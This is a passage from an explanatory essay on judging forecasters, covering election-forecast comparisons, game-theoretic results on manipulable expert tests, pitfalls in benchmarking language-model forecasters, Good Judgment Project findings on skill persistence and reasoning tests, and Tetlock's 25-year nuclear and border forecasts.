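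Even with vote margins, it takes many elections to tell which of two good forecasters is better. If both have typical errors of 3 points and their predictions differ by one point, the better one gains 0.08 bits of evidence per election and needs about 62 elections to show that it is better. Gelman agrees with Grimmer and colleagues about this. He wrote that he wouldn't claim The Economist's models were the best, because "there's just no way to know."

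The more accurate of two forecasting methods can change within a few elections. In 2008 and 2012, forecasts based on polls came closer to the vote shares than the average of forecasts based on the economy and incumbency. In 2016 and 2020 the economic forecasts were closer, with an average error of 0.3 points against 1.2 for the polls. Over all four elections the average errors were almost equal, at 0.9 points for the polls and 1.0 for the economic forecasts. This comparison slightly favors the economic forecasts, since Grimmer and colleagues averaged ten or more of them each year, which cancels some of their individual errors, and compared that average with single poll-based models.

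When too few questions have resolved to tell skill from luck, a listener can examine how someone made the forecast. Gelman thinks this works for identifying bad forecasts. Some models gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016, which can happen when a modeler overlooks polling errors unrelated to sample size, such as one party's supporters answering less often. Statisticians had studied such errors for decades, so people could have objected to the 99% before the election. Grimmer and colleagues are less hopeful. They accept that examining methods can rule out psychics and "prescient barn animals", but think that arguments between serious forecasters are hard to settle by theory alone.

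A listener can rule out the worst forecasters in an afternoon by inspecting their reasoning, while counting their wins and losses would take decades to do the same. But she will usually be left with several who look equally sensible.

### Can someone who knows nothing pass a test?

The calculations so far assume that forecasters say what they believe, but some may instead choose their forecasts to pass the listener's test. Economists who study expert testing, a branch of game theory, have worked out how well a tester can detect this, and their results are discouraging.

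Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, start with a weak test. Each day a forecaster states the chance of rain, and the tester rejects her if, after many days, her average forecast is too far from the share of days on which it rained. She can pass without knowing anything about weather by keeping a running total of her forecasts minus the outcomes, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. She says 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative and 0% when it is positive.

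On the first day, a forecaster says 50%. If it rains, her total of forecasts minus outcomes (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) is −0.5, so she says 100% the next day. If it rains again, the total stays at −0.5, and if it doesn't, the total goes to +0.5 and she says 0%. The total is always half a point from zero, so after 100 days her average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true frequency. Yet she is just predicting that tomorrow will be like today. If rain fell at random on half the days, her Brier score would average 0.5, twice as bad as saying 50% every time.

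A harder test would catch this trick, but the forecaster can adapt to that test too. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003), Sandroni showed that for any test that never rejects the truth, someone can produce forecasts that will pass whatever happens. Olszewski and Sandroni allow the test to make a few mistakes. Suppose a test has at most a 5% chance of failing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts she has made. Then someone ignorant can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as she likes, however long the record, though she must choose her forecasts partly at random. Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass essentially any test of this kind that a mathematician could define.

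The proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory. It treats the test as a game in which Nature chooses the weather and the forecaster tries to pass. If Nature had to announce its probabilities first, the forecaster would copy them and almost always pass, because the test rarely rejects the truth. By the theorem, a player who can randomize in this type of game does about as well moving first as moving second. So some random mixture of forecasts does nearly as well even when the forecaster commits to it before Nature chooses.

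These theorems prove that such strategies exist, not that real forecasters use them. They also assume that the tester rules out no possible world in advance, because the test must pass a true expert in all of them. The economist Colin Stewart showed that a tester with prior beliefs about which worlds are likely can generally tell experts from charlatans, if she accepts what those beliefs imply is a small chance of failing a true expert. Any listener who finds some accounts of the world more plausible than others has such beliefs.

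The tester can rule out ignorant forecasters by requiring a forecaster to hand over her whole theory at the start, meaning what she would forecast after every possible sequence of events. The tester can then compare her answers about situations that never arose. Alternatively, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, require the expert to name a date by which she will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. This works for the kinds of process that statisticians normally use. It is similar to asking a pundit who keeps predicting a recession to give a date.

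### What a second forecaster adds

The theorems concern a tester who must pass or fail a single forecaster. The tester can do better with two forecasters if one of them knows the true probabilities. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) compares two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the full sequence of outcomes, the same ratio used to assign credit for the Olympiad bet.

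Suppose a hidden coin toss decides each morning whether the chance of rain that day is 90% or 10%. A forecaster who doesn't see the coin and says 50% every day will pass when tested on her own, because it rains on half the days and nothing in her record shows that anyone could have done better. A rival who sees the coin says 90% or 10% and gains 0.53 bits per day on her on average, so ten days are enough to expect evidence of 32 to 1 in the rival's favor.

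*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) qualifies this guarantee. Either the test identifies the informed expert, or the other expert's forecasts are close to hers. In a version of the example with only one coin toss, the chance of rain is either 90% every day or 10% every day. An ignorant forecaster can start at 50% and use Bayes' rule to learn which it is. The informed expert's lead can then never exceed one bit, because the ignorant forecaster initially gave the true chance a probability of one half. The test may never tell them apart, but after a few days a listener will get nearly the same forecast from either.

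Kavaler and Smorodinsky also looked for the best rule for ranking two forecasters as the outcomes come in. The rule had to treat both alike, and neither forecaster should expect, by her own probabilities, that it would strongly favor the other. Each also had to have some chance of winning if events happened that she thought much more likely than the other did. Essentially only one rule meets these conditions. It gives each forecaster a share proportional to the probability she gave to what happened, as Christiano's original weights for the Olympiad bet did.

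A forecaster can win a comparison and still be wrong. In one example, a fair coin decides whether it rains, one forecaster always says 60%, and the other always says 10%. The first gains an average of 0.71 bits of evidence per day on the second, so after about a week the odds in her favor are 32 to 1, even though the true chance of rain is 50%.

### Forecasters that answer hundreds of questions at once

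A language model can answer 500 forecasting questions in an afternoon, more than any human forecaster could answer carefully in that time. This speed seems to remove the shortage of data that makes election forecasters so hard to judge.

It also reduces the number of questions needed to compare models, because every model can answer the same ones. *ForecastBench* (2024), a continually updated set of forecasting questions for AI systems, compares models this way. Scoring models on the same questions cancels out the effect of some questions being harder for everyone. If the forecasters who say 80% and 70% about events with a true chance of 80% answer the same questions, about 175 are enough for a 95% chance that the better one has the lower average Brier score. If they answer different questions, they need about 2,250 each.

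The limits that theorems place on testing experts may not apply to models. A frozen model comes close to being a whole theory, because a tester can describe any imaginary sequence of events to it and get its forecast. Nobody could do this with a human pundit for thousands of sequences.

But 500 questions count as 500 only if they are independent. ForecastBench's statistical tests assume they are, and its developers were partly reassured by the variety of topics and sources. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found less variety than that suggests. The questions lean heavily towards security and defense, and many are built from the same few templates about whether conflict in some region will increase. With a correlation of only 0.01 between successes on different questions, 500 questions provide about as much evidence as 83 independent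 ones.

#### Betting everything on one event

Correlated questions also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that had to predict the politics of 2025 before the November 2024 presidential election. Many answers depended on who would win. An honest forecaster averages over both possibilities, but a system that treats one winner as certain will look highly skilled half the time.

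Suppose an election between A and B is even, and each of 100 questions has a 90% chance of resolving yes if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who says 90% on every question expects a score of 0.09 if A wins and 0.73 if B wins, which averages to 0.41, worse than the honest score. But if some gamblers back A and others back B, one of them will top the table whoever wins. The gambler's successes on any two questions have a correlation of 0.64, so all 100 questions provide less evidence of skill than two independent ones would.

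The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had arranged his answers to maximize his chance of winning, not the accuracy of each one. It is unclear whether language models do something similar. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing them from several starting dates, so that no single election or pandemic affects every test. This increases T in the formula for elections, while adding questions about the same year does not.

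#### Questions about a past that the model already knows

The cleanest test is to collect forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. Developers don't want to wait, so they usually run a *backtest*, in which a model is supposed to get only information from before some past date and predict what happened next. A backtest can go wrong because information from after that date leaks into it.

Sometimes a forecaster can infer the answer from the question itself. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a tester in 2025 includes that question because its answer is known, the answer must be no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way. In a third, which researchers had generated from news reports, even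 weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions.

Search engines can also reveal later information when limited to older pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. A model's knowledge may also extend past its official cutoff. One version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November when the prompt specified a later cutoff. This may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed the visit in October.

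A model can also match human forecasters by copying them. Many test questions come from public forecasting sites, and the crowd's estimate may be in the model's training data or easy to find by searching. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose giving every model the crowd's estimate and measuring how far it improves on it. This test is much harder, and it shows listeners what they want to know, which is whether the model adds anything to what they could look up.

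#### Which successes the score rewards

Even without leaks, an average score can hide skill on the questions that matter most. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than the base rate on the others gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who uses the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others gets a better (lower) average of about 0.10. Forecasting 5% for every rare event already scores 0.0475 on those questions, so there is little left to gain on them.

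Calibration can mislead in a similar way. With 100 cardinals in a conclave, someone who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest is much worse calibrated on those 100 questions, though her forecast is more useful. Here her Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better). Paleka and colleagues advise reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together.

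A live test avoids most of the leaks, but nobody can score it until the events happen. A model can answer 500 questions about 2030 today, but most of the answers can't be scored before then.

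## Does forecasting skill last, and what reveals it before there is a record?

Even a record of 500 resolved questions helps identify who will forecast well in the future only if skill lasts from year to year. The best evidence that it does comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that scored the forecasts of thousands of volunteers over four years.

### Four seasons of forecasting

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to forecast world events, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won every year by a wide margin. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the wins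 to finding talented forecasters, training people in probability, putting them in teams, putting the best in elite teams, and combining everyone's forecasts with new algorithms.

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes the forecasting project's rules. Each season lasted nine or ten months and had more than 100 questions. A forecast stood until the volunteer changed it, and the project computed a Brier score for every day. Anyone who skipped a question got the group's average score for it, so it made sense to answer only the questions where you expected to beat that average. Volunteers who forecast on at least 25 questions received a $150 gift certificate ($250 in later seasons), however accurate they were.

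At the end of each season, the project named the top 2% in each experimental group *superforecasters* and invited them to work together in small teams the next season.

### How much of the lead lasted?

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions for two years in a row. We would expect their scores to slip back toward the average the next year (regression toward the mean), because people who finish in the top 2% have usually been lucky as well as skilled, and their luck shouldn't repeat.

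About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all the forecasters, one year's performance had a correlation of 0.65 with the next year's. These figures come from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, which Daniel Kokotajlo quotes in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

The 70% is higher than we would expect from a correlation of 0.65. If scores followed bell curves with that correlation, only about 27% of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. Unless superforecasters could keep their status without doing so, something besides lasting skill must have helped them. The most likely explanation is that they worked in elite teams. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, these teams significantly outperformed every other group, and their members were more likely to share news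 and ask each other questions. The superforecasters' second-year results therefore reflect both their original skill and the help they received, which a pundit who becomes famous after one success doesn't get.

The correlation of 0.65 is also at the high end. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the project's leaderboard rankings correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. Rankings in its prediction markets, where people traded on outcomes instead of stating probabilities, correlated at only 0.25 and 0.18. When researchers split each person's questions into two random halves, the correlation between them was about 0.75. Both halves cover the same months, so a person's effort and circumstances are much the same in each, but over a year people can get bored or change jobs. Some of the drop from 0.75 to about 0.45 may therefore reflect changes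 in commitment rather than luck.

### What one question is worth

The season-to-season correlation lets us work out how much a single question reveals. As in test theory, treat each score as skill plus luck, and suppose that luck on one question is independent of luck on the others. Let S be the variance of skill between forecasters and L the variance of luck on one question. Averaging over k questions leaves S unchanged but divides L by k. *Reliability*, the share of the differences between forecasters' average scores that reflects skill, is then

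reliability over k questions = S ÷ (S + L ÷ k)

If everyone answers two separate sets of k questions, this is also the correlation between their two average scores. So the correlation r between two seasons gives the ratio of L to S, and from that the reliability of one question:

reliability of one question = r ÷ (k − (k − 1) × r)

If scores over 100 questions have a reliability of 0.65, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a single question a reliability of 0.65 ÷ 35.65, or about 0.018. Luck therefore accounts for over 98% of the variance in people's scores on one question, about 54 times as much as skill.

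Reliability also tells us how far to shrink an estimate towards the average:

best guess of the next score = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

A forecaster who scores better than 99% of others on one question is 2.3 standard deviations better than average on that question. On the next question, we should expect her to be 0.018 × 2.3, or about 0.04, standard deviations better than average, which is hardly noticeable.

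Our opinion of her skill should change more than our expectation of her next score, because forecasters differ much less in skill than in their scores on a single question. The table shows what to conclude about a forecaster whose average score beats 99% of others, for different numbers of questions.

| Questions answered | Reliability | Best guess of her skill | Chance she is truly in the top 2% |
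|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | better than 62% of forecasters | 4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | better than 82% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.65 | better than 97% | 38% |
| 500 | 0.90 | better than 99% | 69% |

One excellent score doubles the chance that a forecaster is in the top 2%, from 2% to 4%. Even after a full season, she is more likely than not to be outside the top 2%.

These figures depend on the assumption that skill and luck follow bell curves, although a Brier score has a best possible value and can't be much better than average on an easy question. They also depend on the assumptions that every question is equally informative, that nobody's skill changes, that the forecaster comes from the same pool as the volunteers, and that we would have heard of her whatever her score. The last is rarely true when we know of a forecaster because of a famous correct prediction.

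The assumption that everyone answered all 100 questions probably matters most. If the typical volunteer answered only 25, the number required for the gift certificate, the same correlation of 0.65 implies a reliability of about 0.07 for one question. The random halves in Atanasov and Himmelstein had about 21 questions per person and a correlation of 0.75, which implies 0.12. But a season-to-season correlation of 0.45 over 100 questions implies only 0.008. Across this range of reliabilities, one score that beats 99% of others raises the chance that someone is in the top 2% to between 3% and 9%.

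### Reasoning tests against a track record

Someone who needs forecasts now can't wait for 100 questions to resolve. Researchers call this the cold start problem, and one response is to give new forecasters psychological tests. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, 2021) measured how useful such tests are and how soon a track record becomes more useful than the tests.

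The data came from two seasons of a later IARPA tournament that assigned forecasters to research groups at random. The 2018 season had 188 questions, and the analysis covers 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts. The 2019 season had 398 questions and 547 people whom the researchers paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs.

Before the first season, the volunteers spent an average of 51 minutes on tests. They completed number series and visual patterns, answered questions about probability, and worked on puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. They also took a politics quiz and filled in questionnaires about how they think. These results, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. A shorter set of tests explained 11% in the second season.

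To find when a track record became a better predictor than the tests, Himmelstein and colleagues sorted the questions by the date they resolved. They scored everyone on the first 10 questions, then the first 20, and so on up to 80, and each time used the scores to predict accuracy on the remaining questions. The track record was the better predictor once 20 questions had resolved. The same was true in the second season, when they checked after every 20 questions.

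But the track record in this comparison included how many forecasts each person had made as well as their accuracy. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts was the best single predictor until about 40 questions had resolved. Repeatedly revising a forecast shows diligence, and researchers can count forecasts before any outcome is known. Among the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session, diligence varied less and past accuracy was the best predictor from the start. Adding the first 20 results didn't improve the volunteers' model enough to justify the extra complexity, and by that stricter standard a clear benefit came only after about 60 results.

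Once enough questions had resolved, the tests added nothing to the predictions made from past accuracy. Himmelstein and colleagues checked this on a final set of held-out questions. Predictions from the tests alone had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on these questions in the first season and 0.21 in the second. Predictions from past accuracy alone had correlations of up to 0.41 and 0.55, and predictions from both had correlations of 0.39 and 0.54.

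The way the researchers scored past accuracy also affected how well it predicted later accuracy. Forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, so someone who says 90% a week before an election deserves less credit than someone who said it six months earlier. After 80 questions in the first season, a plain average that ignored timing could explain 34% of the differences in later accuracy. A model that adjusted for timing and for how well each question separates good forecasters from bad ones could explain 57%. So when judging a famous prediction, we should ask how long before the event the forecaster made it.

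### Signals that need no outcomes

Reasoning tests are only one way to look for skill without waiting for outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein sorted the signals researchers have tried into five kinds: past accuracy, closeness to the crowd, behavior, psychological traits and expertise. They compared these signals among 515 Good Judgment Project members who had worked alone, using half of each person's questions to predict accuracy on the other half.

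| Signal | Correlation with better accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Making small changes to forecasts | 0.45 |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| First forecasts far from 50% | 0.15 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Open-mindedness, by questionnaire | 0.10 |
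| Advanced degree | about 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Squaring a measure's correlation with accuracy gives the share of the differences in accuracy that the measure explains, so closeness to the crowd explains 36% and reasoning tests explain about 7%.

#### Closeness to the crowd

Researchers measure how close a forecaster is to the crowd by computing a Brier score with the crowd's combined forecast in place of the outcome. This works because the errors of many people partly cancel out, so the crowd is more accurate than most of its members. If the crowd says 80% and one person says 30%, that person is probably wrong. Researchers can compute this score as soon as several people have answered, even for a question about 2050.

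Scoring forecasters by how closely they match the crowd works only if they can't see the crowd's forecast, since otherwise anyone could copy it. The volunteers in this comparison couldn't see it. The method is worst at judging the kind of forecaster who makes a famous prediction, because forecasters lose points for disagreeing with the crowd even when they turn out to be right. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that it may be of limited use for finding accurate people with unusual views.

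Forecasting close to the crowd is a better sign of skill in someone who also makes confident forecasts. When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined all the signals that can be measured without knowing outcomes, the strongest was a first forecast close to the crowd, followed by a first forecast far from 50%. Someone who forecasts 50% on every question will be fairly close to the crowd on many of them without knowing much.

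#### Small, frequent changes

The most accurate forecasters in the project changed their forecasts often and by small amounts, while less skilled ones tended to confirm their first forecast, or to change it rarely and by a lot. Atanasov and colleagues explain how they measure this behavior with an imaginary forecaster who is asked whether Bashar al-Assad will lose power in Syria by a certain date. She starts at 25%, confirms that forecast by entering 25% again, then moves to 45% and later to 9%. Her two changes, of 20 and 36 percentage points, average 28.

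The two habits seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small changes did better on reasoning tests, and their advantage in accuracy came from better first forecasts, which needed less correction. People who made frequent changes knew more, were more open-minded, looked up more information and improved over time. Large changes can also be a sign of overreacting to news, which Denrell and Fang blamed for many spectacular hits.

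This may be the easiest signal for a listener to check in a public forecaster. If someone has published several estimates of the same thing, the listener can see how often the estimates changed and by how much. But this is only a correlation, found among people who were trying to be accurate, and a pundit who learned that listeners trust small changes could easily start making them.

#### Tests, traits and credentials

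Reasoning tests were the best of the psychological measures, and questionnaires did worse. Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts distinguished "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were better calibrated, with a correlation of 0.35 between thinking like a fox and calibration. The idea became famous, but in the Good Judgment Project the correlation between thinking like a fox and accuracy was only 0.08, which could have been chance. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that a well-known questionnaire becomes less useful once people learn which answers make them look good.

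Credentials were nearly useless for identifying good forecasters. Besides the zeros in the table, Atanasov and Himmelstein cite research in which doctors working on a clinical trial predicted its results no better than independent observers did. Tetlock's 2005 study found that experts whom governments, businesses and the media consulted more often tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33).

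Knowledge may still matter. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that the project's best forecasters understood geopolitics better than the rest, were better at spotting patterns and were more open-minded. According to AI Impacts, a model combining traits, training, teamwork and behavior correlated with accuracy at 0.64 in that research, about as strongly as a year's track record did. But the model required observing people while they forecast, so it doesn't help with a stranger who has made one prediction.

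### A one-hour test of forecasting

In November 2024 Himmelstein, Tetlock and others released *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an hour-long test meant to replace a months-long tournament. They report that it explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy about a wide variety of events, a correlation of 0.87. That is much stronger than any signal in the table, including past accuracy.

This is partly because the test includes real forecasting questions, so some of its predictive power comes from past accuracy. A former Good Judgment Project participant who writes the newsletter Telling the Future says the reasoning tasks alone explain about 40% of the variation. The newsletter puts the total at more than 60%, lower than the 75%. The hour includes only the time a person spends taking the test. The reasoning tasks can be scored at once, but the forecasting questions take a month or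 more to resolve.

The way the researchers measured accuracy also helps. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, using data from the same project. People forecast quantities that change over time, such as economic figures, and gave several numbers for each one to show the range they expected. Their score depended on how far each number was from the actual value, with larger penalties when the value was extreme compared with their range. Luck should matter less here than with yes/no questions, because the score reflects how far off the forecaster was as well as what happened.

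A test can't explain more of the variance in a score than the part that isn't luck. With a reliability of 0.65, even a perfect measure of skill would explain only 65% of the variance in scores from one Good Judgment Project season. A test could therefore explain 75% only if the accuracy scores contained less luck or were statistically corrected to remove it. If they were corrected, the 75% would describe how well the test measures skill, not how well it predicts a forecaster's next set of results.

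Tests also predict accuracy better in groups whose abilities vary widely. Among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, nearly all of whom had a degree, reasoning tests had a correlation of only 0.27 with accuracy. Merkle and colleagues recruited their first 170 participants on Facebook and found correlations of about 0.7. In a tournament open only to people with an IQ above 140, IQ would predict very little of the difference in accuracy.

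The test is less good at finding exceptional forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that two-thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. If 2% of test-takers are that good, someone who scores in the top quarter has only about a 5% chance of being one of them. *Telling the Future* reports that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, and suggests that it may miss whatever separates the best from the competent.

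#### Choosing the next test from the last answer

Merkle and colleagues tried to shorten the reasoning tasks with *adaptive testing*, which some university entrance exams use. Someone who has already got many questions wrong will probably get a hard one wrong too, so there is little point in asking it. An adaptive test estimates the person's ability after each answer and then picks the question that will improve that estimate most. Merkle and colleagues chose whole tests this way instead of single questions. They also divided each test's value by the minutes it took, so that a quick test could be chosen over a slower, slightly better one.

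One of the most useful tests takes only two or three minutes. It checks for *denominator neglect*, the tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because nine is more than one. Scores on this test alone correlated above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. The correlation was 0.61 for a 17-minute set of tests, 0.67 for a 38-minute set, and 0.70 for the full 103-minute set, so the last hour added very little.

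Choosing good tests mattered more than tailoring their order to each person, because the procedure picked nearly the same order for everyone. Merkle and colleagues simulated the procedure with data from 146 people who had already taken every test, so it still needs a trial with new people. They did repeat the main result in a second group of 1,194 people, using the scoring rules from the first group, and the correlation was about 0.67. The tests again gave more information about weak forecasters than strong ones.

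### Ten questions from the expert's own field

General reasoning tests may not help much in choosing between, say, five volcanologists. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for such cases that tests experts on their own subject. Before forecasting, the experts answer about ten questions from their field whose answers the organizer knows or soon will. For each question they give a range, usually as a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

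Cooke's method scores each expert on calibration, which here means whether the true values fall inside the expert's ranges about as often as they should, and on how narrow those ranges are. Narrowness matters because a forecast that a volcano will erupt some time in the next million years is almost certainly right but of little use. The organizer multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight in the combined forecast, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

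Ten questions are enough to detect severe overconfidence, although it can take more than 100 to separate two good forecasters. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time has a 93% chance of capturing at least eight answers out of ten. An expert whose 90% ranges contain it only half the time has a 5.5% chance. Capturing eight or more therefore favors the first expert by a Bayes factor of 17. The factor is only 1.4 when the comparison is with a mildly overconfident expert, whose ranges contain the truth 80% of the time.

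So the weights should be good at removing the worst experts and poor at ranking the rest, which is the main point in dispute. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that the method's successes came largely from the same questions used to set the weights. On questions held back from the weighting, he found no clear advantage over treating all the experts equally. Abigail Colson and Cooke replied in 2017 with a study of 33 expert panels. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest, and the weighted forecasts did better overall in 26 panels. The equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated on the held-back questions, but the weighted ones did better overall because their ranges were much narrower. The result therefore depends on how much precision is worth compared with calibration.

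Attempts to use the idea outside expert panels have had modest results. Himmelstein and colleagues asked their forecasters how confident they were in each answer to the politics quiz. Those who were overconfident later made slightly less accurate forecasts, with correlations of about 0.15 in both seasons. The researchers call this a narrow version of Cooke's method because it used true/false questions about general politics instead of asking for ranges on questions in each person's specialty.

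Even Colson and Cooke's check used only test questions. Organizers turn to expert panels because nobody knows the answers to the questions they care about, and many of those answers, such as how long a nuclear waste store will stay sealed, will remain unknown for decades.

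## Does skill at short-range questions carry over to forecasts years ahead?

Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions were about events one to six months ahead, so its finding that skill lasts may not hold for forecasts about 2040. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues similarly argue in *Individual foresight* that research on superforecasters concentrates on accuracy and doesn't fully account for time.

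An unpublished report that the project sent to IARPA after its fourth year gives some evidence about longer horizons. Luke Muehlhauser describes it in his review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy. The researchers scored forecasters by the chance that an event that happened had received a higher probability than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary volunteers scored close to 0.5. Superforecasters scored well above it, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with skill declining fairly slowly over longer periods, though nobody tested that. Few questions ran for a year, so the 375-day result probably comes from a small number of them.

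In the research behind his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts longer-range questions, such as whether a legislature's majority party would still have its majority two elections later, and whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over five years. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. Experts struggled to beat people from other fields, and they struggled to beat base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators.

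Muehlhauser checked the scores of Tetlock's experts and found a smaller gap than he had assumed between forecasts for one or two years and forecasts for roughly three to five. Tetlock's book also has little evidence about longer periods, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he wrote it. Even so, people often cite his later statement that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" as proof that nobody can forecast further ahead.

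### Bombs and borders over 25 years

Some of Tetlock's experts had made 25-year forecasts too, and the last of those came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question about a slightly different list, and also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

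The researchers deliberately chose slow-changing matters, because nobody could name the American president 25 years ahead, but someone might know which countries were likely to build a bomb. The researchers counted four of the 13 people and 11 of the 34 as specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 34 as specialists in border conflicts. The rest were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

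| Brier score (0 to 1, lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows show the score of someone who gave every country a probability equal to the rate at which such events actually occurred. Nobody could have known those rates in 1988 or 1997, so this benchmark is hard to beat.

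All the scores get worse at longer horizons, but partly for a reason unrelated to skill. Only 2% of the nuclear questions had resolved yes after five years, compared with 12% after 25, and rare events are easier to score well on. A fairer measure is how much smaller people's errors were than the base-rate forecaster's at each horizon. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about two-thirds smaller at ten years and half as large at 25. Skill faded faster on borders, where both groups' errors were about a third smaller at five and ten years but only an eighth smaller at 25.

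The nuclear specialists raised fewer false alarms than the generalists, even though specialists have a motive to exaggerate the dangers that make their field important. When the specialists gave a country a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock's team, used the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the Good Judgment Project. On the 25-year nuclear forecasts, the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89, which is extraordinarily good. The team suspected that the questions were easy and the forecasters unusually gifted. For example, the list of possible nuclear powers included Sweden and Brazil, which an attentive newspaper reader could have dismissed. The specialists still did better when the team counted only the countries that did go nuclear.

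The 25-year forecasts contain only five yes answers, and these come from three events, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both the 1988 and the 1997 lists. Pakistan's 1998 tests also followed India's the same year. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate pieces of evidence, which makes the specialists' lead look much firmer than it is. The specialists had foreseen perhaps two developments, one in South Asia and one in North Korea.

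#### Does a good 25-year record help with 100 years?

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The nuclear specialists' average was 11% and the generalists' was 18%. No such attack came, so the specialists scored better, but the Bayes factor between the two averages is only 0.89 ÷ 0.82, or 1.09, about an eighth of a bit. If an attack had come, the generalists would have gained 0.7 bits on the specialists. Tetlock and colleagues warn that one ill-timed nuclear war would be enough for top forecasters to lose their position.

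The specialists put the chance of an attack within 100 years at 40% and the generalists at 42%, so it makes little difference which group a listener follows. For 50 years ahead the averages were 29% and 30%. Given that no attack had come by 2022, those figures imply a 20% chance of one between 2022 and 2047 according to the specialists and 15% according to the generalists. The specialists had been less worried about the first 25 years, and scored better as a result, but they were if anything more worried about the next 25. With 34 people the difference may be due to chance, but it shows how little a good record on one period can reveal about the next.

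Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the Brier scores and extended it to 100 years. At 100 years, the nuclear specialists would still beat someone who always says 50%, while the border forecasts would fall to that level soon after 50 years.

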